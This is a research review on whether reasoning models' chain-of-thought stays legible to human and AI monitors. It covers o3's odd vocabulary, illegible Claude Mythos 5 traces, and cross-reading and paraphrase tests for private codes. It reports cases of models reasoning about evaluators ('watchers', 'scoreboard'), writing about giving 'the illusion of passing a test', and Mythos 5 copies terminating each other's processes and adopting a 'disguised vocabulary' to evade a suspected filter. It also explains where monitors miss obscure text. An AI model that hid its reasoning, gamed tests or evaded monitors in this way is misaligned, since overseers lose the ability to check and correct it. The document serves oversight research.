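The strange words appeared more often on science questions than in tests of whether the model would scheme. This is evidence against the words being a code for hiding misconduct, since a model answering an organic chemistry question has little misconduct to hide.

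Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research has read an unusually large number of these traces. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen informally estimates that the words make good sense about a third of the time and little sense otherwise. The researchers first hoped to compile a dictionary, but the words' meanings varied too much with context.

Some of the words are easy to understand. The model often writes "let's craft" before composing an answer, using "craft" in its ordinary sense, though more often than most people would. In one trace it proposes to "inspect vantage of conversation", which seems to mean looking at the situation from a certain point of view. Both uses are at most shorthand. "Marinade" appears mostly in loops of repeated words, and Schoen doesn't suggest a meaning for it.

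"Illusions" is harder to classify. Where Schoen can interpret it, its meaning is close to the English one, as when the model writes about giving the illusion of passing a test. The phrase "disclaim illusions" also seems somewhat more coherent than "illusions" alone. But the model often uses the word where no interpretation fits. Schoen acknowledges that this evidence is biased, because the uses people can interpret are the ones closest to English. The estimate of one-third therefore describes how much a human reader can interpret, and the other two-thirds may or may not be meaningful to the model.

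Schoen's best guess is that training made the words common for some unknown reason and that the model then found occasional uses for them. On this view, "illusions" began as text with no function and became a partial convention. Schoen thinks most of the strange text is much closer to noise than to an elaborate code, and compares the traces to notes on a phone that make some sense to the person who wrote them.

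### Words that changed meaning during training

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, tracks several words over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first, but as training went on it used them more frequently, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario it was in. "Scoreboard", for example, might first refer to part of a task and later to whatever was grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces to find these terms, because the words don't stand out the way "disclaim" and "overshadow" do.

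This is some of the best evidence that words can change meaning during reinforcement learning of a large model. But a reader can often work out the new meanings. In an earlier report on Apollo's research with OpenAI, The Decoder describes "watchers" as a fairly stable term for human overseers, which is close to the word's ordinary meaning. A monitor could flag this usage if it had been given the definition, but otherwise it might misread "the watchers may check" as a remark about characters in the task.

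The most arbitrary of these usages is probably "Redwood". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the model used its name for almost anything to do with safety or testing. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five test environments the researchers examined. Another safety organisation's name would have worked equally well, so the usage looks like a small convention. METR's evaluators had taken the name literally, and wrote that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed their tests to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya inferred the broader meaning from how the model used the word in different environments. A reader with enough examples can therefore work out the convention, but could easily misread a single trace.

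Reinforcement learning on outcomes may not have caused the strangest passages. In a comment under *the unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen reports that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer in o3 before its safety training. Schoen attributes most of the repetition to this training, which included supervised fine-tuning on traces. Shifts in meaning had already appeared before the safety training, so they probably have a different cause from the repetition, even though both occur in the same traces.

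Schoen says that OpenAI models from GPT-5 onwards often replace the last word of a sentence with a blank space and quotation marks. This matches the stray quotation marks in the GPT-5 lines that METR found. A reader can sometimes guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, but the blank itself conveys nothing. If the blank helps the model, it most likely does so by giving it extra computing time.

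### Illegible reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

Claude models had a reputation for readable traces until Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. Most of the difficulty comes from jargon and clipped writing, but a few passages are almost completely illegible.

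Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Two older Claude models summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read some of the summaries and transcripts. In a few training environments, reasoning became illegible during long attempts, as the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

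The review doesn't give a rate for illegible reasoning across all of training. A summary can make a confused trace sound clearer than it is, but reviewers can hardly avoid summaries at this scale. According to Schoen, the reasoning for a single attempt in one test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, ran to about 100 million tokens.

The model typically returned to normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. Tools require correctly formatted commands and people need readable replies, so training would favor ordinary usage at those points. The switch shows that the model still had its ordinary vocabulary but had learned to write differently in the middle of a long calculation than at the end. A monitor that reads only the last few lines before an action would miss most of the strange text.

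The clearest documented example of an intended code comes from Mythos 5. Several copies of the model were working on maths problems when a fault put them in the same workspace, and they began to shut down one another's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic found this through routine monitoring, and that phrase was itself readable. Anthropic reports it as a single incident and doesn't print any of the vocabulary, so it's unclear whether a monitor could have understood it.

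### Reading the card-puzzle trace

The least legible traces came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in understandable language, but in most of the long attempts its language became incomprehensible. One passage, which Anthropic published as an extreme example, consists mostly of card symbols, arrows and hyphens, with rows of skulls and occasional words in capitals.

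Much of the language can still be worked out. The following reading is an interpretation that nobody has checked against the positions in the game. The puzzle appears to be a version of the solitaire game FreeCell, in which a player arranges cards in columns in descending order, alternating red and black, and can set single cards aside in a few spaces called cells.

| In the trace | Likely meaning | Evidence for this reading |
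|---|---|---|
| 7♣→8♥ | Move the seven of clubs onto the eight of hearts | At least six moves in the passage put a card on one of the opposite colour and the next rank up |
| {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | These three cards fill all the cells | The passage also has "{6♠}+2" and "{6♠ 9♥}+1", which both add up to three |
| 💀 | This plan doesn't work | Skulls follow plans that need more cells than there are |

A reader who knows these three symbols can understand one of the strangest-looking parts, "{6♠ J♦ 9♥ 2♣}-=-FOUR", which is followed by four skulls. The plan fails because it would leave four cards waiting at once in only three cells. The model then looks for another order of moves that would free a cell sooner.

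Some of the invented jargon also makes sense in context. To "dig" a column apparently means to remove cards until a buried one is free, and a card "drains" when it moves from its cell to a column. "Cap" seems to mean how many cards the player can move together. In the trace, it is 1 when the cells are full, which is right for FreeCell because moving a longer run requires somewhere to put the other cards.

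Other parts remain unclear. The labels "(ii)" and "(iv)" refer to a list that precedes the printed passage. The number of skulls varies, which may or may not be meaningful. The trace also includes "verdammt", German for "damn", and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH", which seem to contribute nothing to the solution.

On this reading, most of the passage is shorthand. Its arrows and card symbols are public notation, and the rules of the game explain much of the rest. "Drain" is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since "release" would have worked as well, but the word's ordinary meaning helps the reader guess. This supports the forum writer in *the slogan strikes again* who considers the trace readable to anyone who knows the notation. But a reader needs time and knowledge of the game, and a monitor working through thousands of such pages might have neither. Traces about card games are also unusually easy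 to decode because a reader can check each guess against fixed rules. A reader would have fewer ways to check guesses about a trace written in the same style on an open-ended research problem.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. For the model's *System Card* (2026), the company reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase of training. Illegible thinking had increased since Opus 4.8, while unfaithful thinking had decreased. A developer that tracked only one of these could therefore misjudge how well it can oversee the model.

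Two Claude models in a row had harder-to-read traces than Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't compare them with each other, so this isn't evidence of a steady decline. The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives no result on legibility. It describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, which the company regards as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model could use that ability to make its traces easier or harder to read.

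The cause of the change is also unclear. Before publishing the June card, Anthropic had a Claude model compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. The Claude model listed legibility among the ways Mythos 5 had become worse. It added that staff had expected some of the declines as side effects of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but it didn't specify which declines. More reinforcement learning could have made the traces denser, and so could a change in how Anthropic treats them during training.

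### What more reading would not settle

Reading more traces would improve guesses about what the words mean, but it couldn't show whether a usage is arbitrary, because a trace contains only the word the model chose, not the others that would have worked. Comparing word frequencies with web text has the same limitation. It shows that "overshadow" is unusual, but a word could be unusual because it is the best one for an unusual purpose.

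Readers can't tell from how a passage looks whether it helps the model. Some traces from GPT-5 and its successors contain long runs of dots that look useless, but Schoen cites experiments in which models seemed to compute something useful over such filler. Conversely, reasoning models often copy out the whole question before they start work, although they can already see it. The copy is readable, but much of it may be unnecessary.

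It is also hard to tell whether another training run would have produced the same words. "Marinade" and "illusions" appear in traces from o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the later models may not have arrived at them independently. Commenters under *the unintelligibility is ours* suggest that the three models may share a pretrained base, and 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the later ones partly on o3's traces.

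Another commenter has read traces from many other companies' models, including Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and several Chinese models, and found nothing as unintelligible as o3's. This fits the idea that the vocabulary is an accident of OpenAI's training. But those companies also used different data and methods, so comparing their models with o3 can't isolate the effect of chance. To isolate it, OpenAI would have to train o3 again from the same starting point with a different random seed and check whether the new model's traces also mentioned marinade.

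## How to test whether outsiders can read a trace

Cross-reading can test whether others can use a model's traces by giving them to a different reader. The results can go in a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each reader, like cross-play scores in Hanabi. Checking whether a second, separately trained o3 also uses the word "marinade" would show whether o3's vocabulary was an accident, but not whether anyone else could use its traces.

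### A grid of writers and readers

The grid needs an extra row for readers with no trace, because a language model can solve some problems without one. In this invented example, A and B are sibling runs and C belongs to another model family. Each number is the percentage of problems the reader solves.

| Trace from | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A | 90 | 85 | 50 |
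| B | 85 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 90 |

A's own trace raises its score by 50 points. The same trace raises B's score by 45 points and C's by only 10. Dividing an outsider's gain by the writer's own gain gives the transferred share:

T(w, r) = ( J(w, r) − J(∅, r) ) / ( J(w, w) − J(∅, w) )

Here J(w, r) is reader r's score when given a trace from writer w, and ∅ means no trace. The share is 45/50 = 0.9 for B and 10/50 = 0.2 for C. C would have scored 40% with no trace, so without the baseline, its score of 50% might be mistaken for partial understanding.

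C gains 50 points from its own traces, so weak reading ability alone doesn't explain its poor results with A's. A and B seem to share some habit that C lacks. If each run had developed its own conventions, B would have done badly with A's traces too.

The share can mislead when a reader has little room to improve. Suppose a fourth reader, D, solves 80% of the problems unaided and 90% with A's trace. D then does as well as A, but its gain is only 10 points, so its share is 0.2, the same as C's. The difference between D and C shows up if we count only the problems each reader fails unaided. If both readers still solve every problem they solved unaided, the trace lets D solve half of the problems it had failed, but lets C solve only a sixth. Some failures are bad luck, so each reader should also get a second attempt without the trace for comparison.

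Small samples also make the share imprecise, because it combines four measured scores. With 100 problems, B's share of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.16 if the scores were independent, so chance alone could move it between about 0.6 and 1.2.

A reader can also score badly by correctly following a trace that leads to a wrong answer. To avoid this, an experimenter can use only problems that the writer solved, or count how often the reader reaches the writer's answer, even when that answer is wrong, as Sullivan and Koller did.

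### Which readers to use

The choice of readers determines which explanations a grid can distinguish. The table gives the transferred share expected from each reader for each kind of text the writer's trace might contain.

| What the trace contains | Earlier checkpoint | Sibling run | Stronger model from another family | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | High | High | High | Possibly low |
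| A convention peculiar to one run | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A convention that this training produces every time | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Text with no function | No gain to share | No gain to share | No gain to share | No gain to share |

An earlier checkpoint is a version of the model that wrote the trace, which its developer saved partway through training. It has the same architecture and pretraining, so if it can't use the finished model's traces, the cause probably arose later in training. The checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model, so the experimenter should check that it can use a plainly written trace for the same problems.

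The best way to test whether a usage is arbitrary is to have a model from a sibling run, which differs only in its random seed, read the trace. But models from sibling runs may be able to interpret each other's traces even when no other reader can. In Hanabi, for example, self-play agents cooperated much better with agents from other runs than with people.

A low score from a model in another family can have many causes, because that model differs from the writer in many ways. A high score is more informative, since it shows that the trace is useful outside the writer's own family. Using a strong outside model helps rule out lack of skill as the reason for a failure. A weak one is also worth testing because it resembles the cheap models that developers may use as monitors.

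People are the slowest and most expensive readers, but the Hanabi results suggest that other models can't fully replace them. A useful test would have people solve problems with the trace, or predict the model's next step, instead of asking them whether the trace seems clear.

### Cross-reading between existing models

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, produced a grid of this kind for five openly available models. They used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's notes. A separate model first deleted any statement of the answer from each trace. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

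| Trace from | Nemotron (1.5B) | OpenThinker (7B) | GPT-OSS (20B) | QwQ (32B) | DAPO-Qwen (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO-Qwen | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

OpenThinker did much better with GPT-OSS's traces (44%) than with its own (24%) or with none (18%). It did as well with GPT-OSS's traces as GPT-OSS itself did, so those traces can't have depended much on a private convention, at least on these problems.

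The transferred share isn't useful here, however, because the writers gained little from their own traces. QwQ's score rose from 36% to 38%, a difference well within chance for 100 problems. OpenThinker gained 19 points from QwQ's traces, which would give a share of 9.5. GPT-OSS's own score fell by 2 points, so its share would be negative. A test for private conventions needs problems that the writer can't solve without its trace.

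Traces also misled readers in the grid. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 45% with no trace to 24% with Nemotron's. Nemotron's reasoning was usually wrong, so GPT-OSS may have scored lower because it followed that reasoning quite well. Across the experiment, sharing a trace raised the rate at which models gave the same answer, right or wrong, from 25% to as much as 66%.

Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on this task by reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and the average accuracy of the five readers given its traces rose from 25% to 44%. In the main experiment, the same readers averaged 29% with no trace. The other model, a small DeepSeek model, improved from 11% to 18%, but its readers' accuracy stayed at about 30%. Readers of both models' traces agreed with one another much more often after the models were trained.

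Sullivan and Koller found that Llama and Gemma traces were harder to read after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Pal and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so their result does not necessarily contradict this. A model that has learned to do the task may write a more definite trace than it did before, but a less readable one than it would have written after training on human solutions. Neither comparison included both the writer's own gain and the gains of sibling runs.

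Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare also rated some of the traces. They found GPT-OSS's steps significantly less clear than DAPO-Qwen's, although the five model readers had done about equally well with both models' traces (39% and 38% correct on average). The study was small and the participants didn't have to solve any problems, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's success with a trace as proof that people can follow it.

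A related experiment measures how much a trace reveals about the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked three models questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without seeing that model's reasoning for its first answer. Llama's reasoning improved predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that helped predict any of the models' answers, such as what the passage did and didn't mention.

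Hong and Roth attribute the remaining 6 points to signals specific to the model. If so, those signals weren't private, because an outsider, GPT-5-mini, used them. For instance, a model might reveal in plain English that it tends not to answer when a passage is vague. Unlike cross-reading, which changes the reader, this test kept the same reader and changed only the model whose answers it had to predict.

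*CoT-X* (2025) covers more pairs of models, using 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. It tested four models from DeepSeek's R1 series and four from Alibaba's Qwen3, each as both writer and reader, for a total of 64 pairs. Traces worked best when the writer and reader came from the same family. Between families, DeepSeek's traces helped Qwen3 readers more reliably than Qwen3's traces helped DeepSeek readers.

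That asymmetry may have little to do with readability. The Qwen3 models were generally better at the exam, and the 8-billion-parameter one beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by more than 40 points when each worked alone, so a Qwen3 reader would tend to score higher whatever trace it received. Subtracting each reader's score without a trace from its score with one would show how much of the family advantage remains.

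The readers also never saw a full long trace. The researchers shortened each one to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, either by cutting off the end or by having Qwen3-32B write a summary. Summaries outperformed cutting by the widest margins when the reader was small or came from the other model family. The researchers suggest this is because rewriting made the style less specific to the writer. But a summary also keeps the conclusion, which cutting often removes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the wording or the content made the difference.

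### When the trace states the answer

A reader can ignore pages of obscure reasoning and still give the trace's answer if the last line is "so the answer is 204". Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much this matters. They had three stronger models write traces and four weaker ones read them. They divided each trace into ten parts and gave the reader more and more of it. In one version the reader had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

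With a complete trace, the readers nearly matched the writers' accuracy. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, the average gap was 0.17 percentage points, although the readers solved only 16% to 46% of the problems with their own reasoning. The small gap may overstate how legible the traces were, because the readers could have copied the answers. When they had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the correct number appeared in the trace. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted any appearance of the number, including coincidental ones.

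Copying was less important on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the readers already knew some of the answers. On ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles whose solutions have many parts, the proportion was 40.1%. But by the time readers first succeeded, they had seen an average of 82.8% of the parts, so deleting only the complete answer would leave most of the solution in the trace.

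When readers could continue the reasoning, they depended much less on the stated answer. On AIME, 88% of their first successes came before the answer appeared. On ZebraLogic, they had seen only 38% of the solution's parts on average when they first succeeded. Readers might have solved some of these problems without the trace, so this version of the test needs a baseline in which they reason from scratch.

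The more revealing test for private conventions is to have an outsider take over partway through a trace. They might still succeed without using the writer's intermediate results.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used such partial traces on a larger scale. Two small models read about 84,000 traces by 12 writers on maths, science and law-school logic problems, and the score was their average accuracy across all stages of the trace. To check for copying, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of writers stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, so copying doesn't explain most of the differences between these writers.

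### When the reader is too weak

A low score may reflect the reader's limits more than the writer's language. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, paired four writers with seven readers on four sets of questions. They took the questions each reader had failed unaided and counted how many it got right with a trace. Depending on the set, the best and worst readers differed by 34 to 50 percentage points, while the best and worst writers differed by 6 to 10. An experimenter who tests just one reader could easily mistake that reader's weakness for a property of the traces.

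A model's size is a poor guide to how well it can read a trace. On commonsense questions, Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, reached the same conclusion as the model that wrote the trace 89% of the time, while Mistral, with seven billion, did so only 33% of the time. The models writing the traces had to end by stating their answer in a fixed format, so Mistral's failures probably weren't caused by obscure reasoning.

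A low baseline can also make a trace look more helpful than it is. Without a trace, Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, answered only 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly. Guessing would have got about 190 right, so the model was probably failing to give its answer in the required form. With a trace, it correctly answered 95% of the questions it had missed. Part of this improvement may have come from the trace showing it how to format an answer.

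Aggarwal and colleagues also had writers insert a fatal error into their own correct traces. On arithmetic problems, the altered traces made readers abandon about half of the answers they had got right unaided. Planting an error is a useful check that readers are following a trace at all, but the altered trace has to make sense. Among the altered traces that the annotators agreed on, about a quarter were incoherent.

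More accurate models may write traces that are harder for weaker models to follow. Roytburg and colleagues found a weak negative correlation, −0.39, between a model's accuracy and how useful its traces were to the small models. Controlling for length barely changed it. Their full ranking is more mixed than their conclusion that the best-performing models' traces rank lowest. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models that wrote traces, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as Kimi-K2-Thinking and ranked third.

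The tendency matters for oversight because developers may use smaller models as monitors. In the same experiments, traces that helped a weak model solve maths and logic problems were also somewhat easier for weak monitors to verify. The relationship was weaker for reasoning that depended on facts.

In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), Luo, Ren and colleagues report a similar experiment with much more capable writers. They gave readers of widely varying ability traces on competition mathematics, without the writer's final answer, and had them respond without reasoning of their own. Every reader could use traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with little loss of accuracy. With the more compact traces from GPT-6 Astra, strong readers came close to Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones fell short. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano fell furthest short, though they still did much better than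 they had without a trace.

This pattern fits shorthand better than a private convention. A reader with greater mathematical ability can fill in omitted algebraic steps, but that ability wouldn't be enough to decode arbitrary labels used only by Astra. GPT-5.4 Nano is also an OpenAI model, so coming from the same company didn't guarantee understanding.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano were about equally good at the problems but recovered different amounts of Astra's accuracy, so ability wasn't the only factor. Weak readers sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the right one was in the trace, so some of their failures weren't due to missing steps. Luo and colleagues compared readers' scores with the writer's without subtracting what each reader could score with no trace. Strong readers may therefore have solved some of the problems without the trace's help. The traces may also differ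 from the reasoning Astra writes in normal use.

Luo and colleagues note that Astra's traces differ from the others in content and correctness, not just compactness, so the experiment doesn't establish that compactness caused the difficulty. They propose writing out the steps that the compact traces omit. If missing steps are the obstacle, this should help weak readers a lot and strong readers hardly at all. A glossary would similarly test for a private convention. Telling readers that "marble" means "ruled out" should help strong and weak readers alike, because neither could have worked it out from the mathematics.

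### When the trace does no work

If a trace doesn't help the model that wrote it, we shouldn't expect it to help anyone else. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, deliberately created such traces. They used artificial school-maths problems for which a program has a record of how every quantity depends on the others, so it can check each step of a solution. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on these problems, changing only the traces in the training data.

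One model trained on traces that belonged to other problems wrote a trace about the wrong problem each time, but still answered 81.7% of the test problems correctly. A model trained to answer without a trace scored 87.6%. Most of the correct answers were on short problems that the network could solve internally.

The mismatched traces probably contain nothing to decode, because the writer itself scores about 6 points lower with them than with no trace. An outsider would get nothing from them either, so a low cross-reading score alone might suggest a private code. The share of the writer's gain that transfers to the outsider is meaningless here because that gain is negative.

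Other models learned from traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences had been shuffled. These models then wrote a shuffled block followed by ordinary sentences. With the first 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of problems that needed 15 steps, compared with 25% for the model with no trace. With 10% shuffled, it did as well as a model with unshuffled traces.

A trace can be partly unreadable and still very useful. It isn't clear how much the scrambled block contributed, because the sentences after it were intact. The block also isn't a convention in the usual sense, since it contained the real names and numbers in random order. A patient outsider might recover its contents, which would be impossible with "marble" and "lantern".

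Even the model trained only on clean traces sometimes wrote traces that didn't support its answers. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in its training, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of these traces passed every check of form and arithmetic, but nearly all of that half had a step that used the wrong quantities. A reader who took over before the end could get the wrong answer because they had understood the trace and followed it.

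These models learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether outcome rewards produce such traces. But the set-up would suit a test of private conventions, because the models are small enough to train many siblings by reinforcement learning, and the program could identify the exact step where a sibling misread another run's trace.

Before testing whether others can read a large model's odd text, the experimenter has to establish that the text matters. Replacing it with neutral tokens can show this more clearly than Jose's removal test did.

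### Paraphrasing the trace

An experimenter can also change the wording of the trace instead of the reader. In a paraphrase test, another model rewrites the trace without changing its ordinary meaning, and the experimenter checks whether the new version is as useful as the original. The rewrite should mostly remove any code hidden in punctuation or in the choice between synonyms. A model might, for example, record a yes or no by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, then rely on that choice later.

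Anthropic ran a test of this kind for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers took 9,000 traces on maths problems from the model's reinforcement learning and had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. For both copies, they cut each final answer down to its boxed result so that the copies couldn't learn from the answer's explanation.

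The copies performed very similarly on an internal maths benchmark. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths traces. The traces came from an earlier checkpoint, but most of the reinforcement learning was complete by then, and Anthropic expected any encoded reasoning to develop gradually.

This is good evidence that any hidden code matters little in mathematics, but it applies less well to other tasks. The illegible traces that Anthropic later published from Claude Mythos 5 came from a card puzzle, where a model has many positions to label and few existing names for them.

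A paraphrase test is also less sensitive to openly strange words than to hidden codes. A paraphraser that doesn't understand "marble Tue, lantern Wed" may copy the odd words. Or it may replace "marble" with "pebble" throughout, which leaves the convention intact because a copy of the base model could learn to use "pebble" just as easily. The convention breaks only if the paraphraser changes the words inconsistently or gives them the wrong meaning.

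Similar scores could also mean that neither copy learned the code. The original model might have developed it through very long reinforcement learning, and 9,000 examples might be too few to teach it to another model. To check this, the researchers could plant a known code in some traces and see whether a copy fine-tuned on them learns it and whether the paraphraser removes it.

What a small score difference means also depends on how much of the code the paraphraser removes. Suppose the original traces give a score 1 point higher than the paraphrases. If paraphrasing erased the whole code, the code added about 1 point. If it erased only a fifth, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the code could add 5 points.

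A more direct version would leave the original model unchanged and paraphrase its trace while it works. Software would pause the model every few sentences, replace them with a paraphrase and let the model continue. This tests the same model that may have learned a private code. But a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the model has had no practice with another writer's style and the paraphraser can introduce mistakes. Paraphrasing traces from a model known to reason plainly would show roughly how large a drop to expect from those causes.

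### Signals that only related models pick up

Tests that retrain a model have another complication, because models with a common origin can influence one another through data that looks meaningless. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model passes on a trait to a "student" model through unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". After they fine-tune the student on the numbers, it sometimes begins to name the cat as its favourite animal.

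Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. Neither reading the numbers nor training an unrelated model on them would reveal anything about cats.

Subliminal learning is a useful warning about sibling readers, but it isn't an example of a private convention. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers happens to change the student's weights so that it becomes more like the teacher. The teacher doesn't use the numbers to encode its preference for cats, and the student doesn't decode them. In ordinary cross-reading, the reader's weights stay fixed, so subliminal learning can't raise its score.

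Subliminal learning could affect a paraphrase test like Anthropic's, in which the students start from the same base model as the writer. If the original traces had produced a better student than the paraphrases, the cause might have been a code that the writer relied on, or a subliminal signal that paraphrasing disturbed. Repeating the test with students from another model family would help distinguish these causes, because an advantage due to a subliminal signal should disappear, while one due to a learnable code should remain.

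The same problem could arise with a monitor fine-tuned on another model's traces. If the two models were related, the monitor might acquire some of the other model's traits along with its vocabulary. Testing the monitor for one suspected trait might not reveal this. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models trained on number sequences can become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, and that testing for the original trait alone can miss this change.

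Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper focuses on models with public weights. If the effect depends on LoRA, researchers could largely avoid it by updating all of the student model's weights.

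## Methods from cooperative games that suppress arbitrary conventions

A paraphrase test checks for a private code after training. Researchers who study cooperative games have also changed the training itself to give agents less reason to form private conventions. One method shuffles the labels a partner sees, and another sets a fixed way for agents to interpret each other's past actions. Others vary the partners or the tasks, or keep the agents' play close to human play. No published work appears to have tested any of these methods on the traces of reasoning models, so it is not yet known whether they would keep traces readable.

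### Other-play: shuffling the labels

Many games have symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and scores unchanged. The five colours in Hanabi can swap names in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, counting the one that changes nothing. Agents trained by self-play settle on one labelling and attach meanings to it. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced along with the lever game, makes this useless by having each agent train with a partner whose labels are shuffled at random. If φ is a relabelling drawn afresh for each game, training maximises

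E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

instead of J(π₁, π₂). In the lever game, a pair that always pulls lever 4 scores 1.0 in self-play but only 1/9 under this objective, because shuffling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine equivalent levers. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent, so shuffling leaves it alone and a pair that pulls it scores 0.9.

In Hanabi training, the software randomly renames the colours for each player separately at the start of every game. If one player hints "blue", the other might see a hint of "yellow" about cards that look yellow to it. The hint still correctly shows which cards share a colour. But a rule such as "blue means discard your first card" stops working, because a blue hint looks blue to the partner only one time in five.

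Other-play raised the average cross-play score of the SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32. For the agents that also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Dropping their colour conventions barely changed the agents' self-play scores (from 23.97 to 23.93 for the plain SAD agents). The board game club members also did better with an other-play agent. When different members played the same deck with the two kinds of agent, the other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

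Shuffling removes only the conventions that depend on telling the colours apart. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule is as arbitrary as the ones shuffling removes, but it treats all colours alike, so renaming them has no effect on it. In later experiments, most other-play agents signalled playable cards by hinting ranks. Five of these agents averaged 22.81 points when paired with a rank-hinting agent, but only 4.05 with an agent that hinted colours for the same purpose. Shuffling can't remove this mismatch because ranks and colours have different roles in the rules, so no symmetry of the game swaps them.

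### When several solutions survive the shuffling

Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can fail even if the agents know every symmetry and learn perfectly. In their example, two players each pull one of two identical levers, see what the other did and then pull again. They gain a point each time they match and lose one each time they don't. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the players can do no better than choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching.

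Both plans average 0.5 points and are optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after an initial success and average −0.5. Some runs of the algorithm learned one plan and some learned the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi may have the same cause. If so, better optimisation wouldn't close the gap.

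They fixed the problem with a tie-breaking function, which ranks the optimal plans so that every developer can pick the top one. Their version scored each plan with a randomly initialised neural network that all the developers shared. They proved that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. Because the shared network is itself an arbitrary convention, they took this as a sign that the problem was badly posed. They proposed letting developers agree only on high-level ideas and having each write their own code, though they admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

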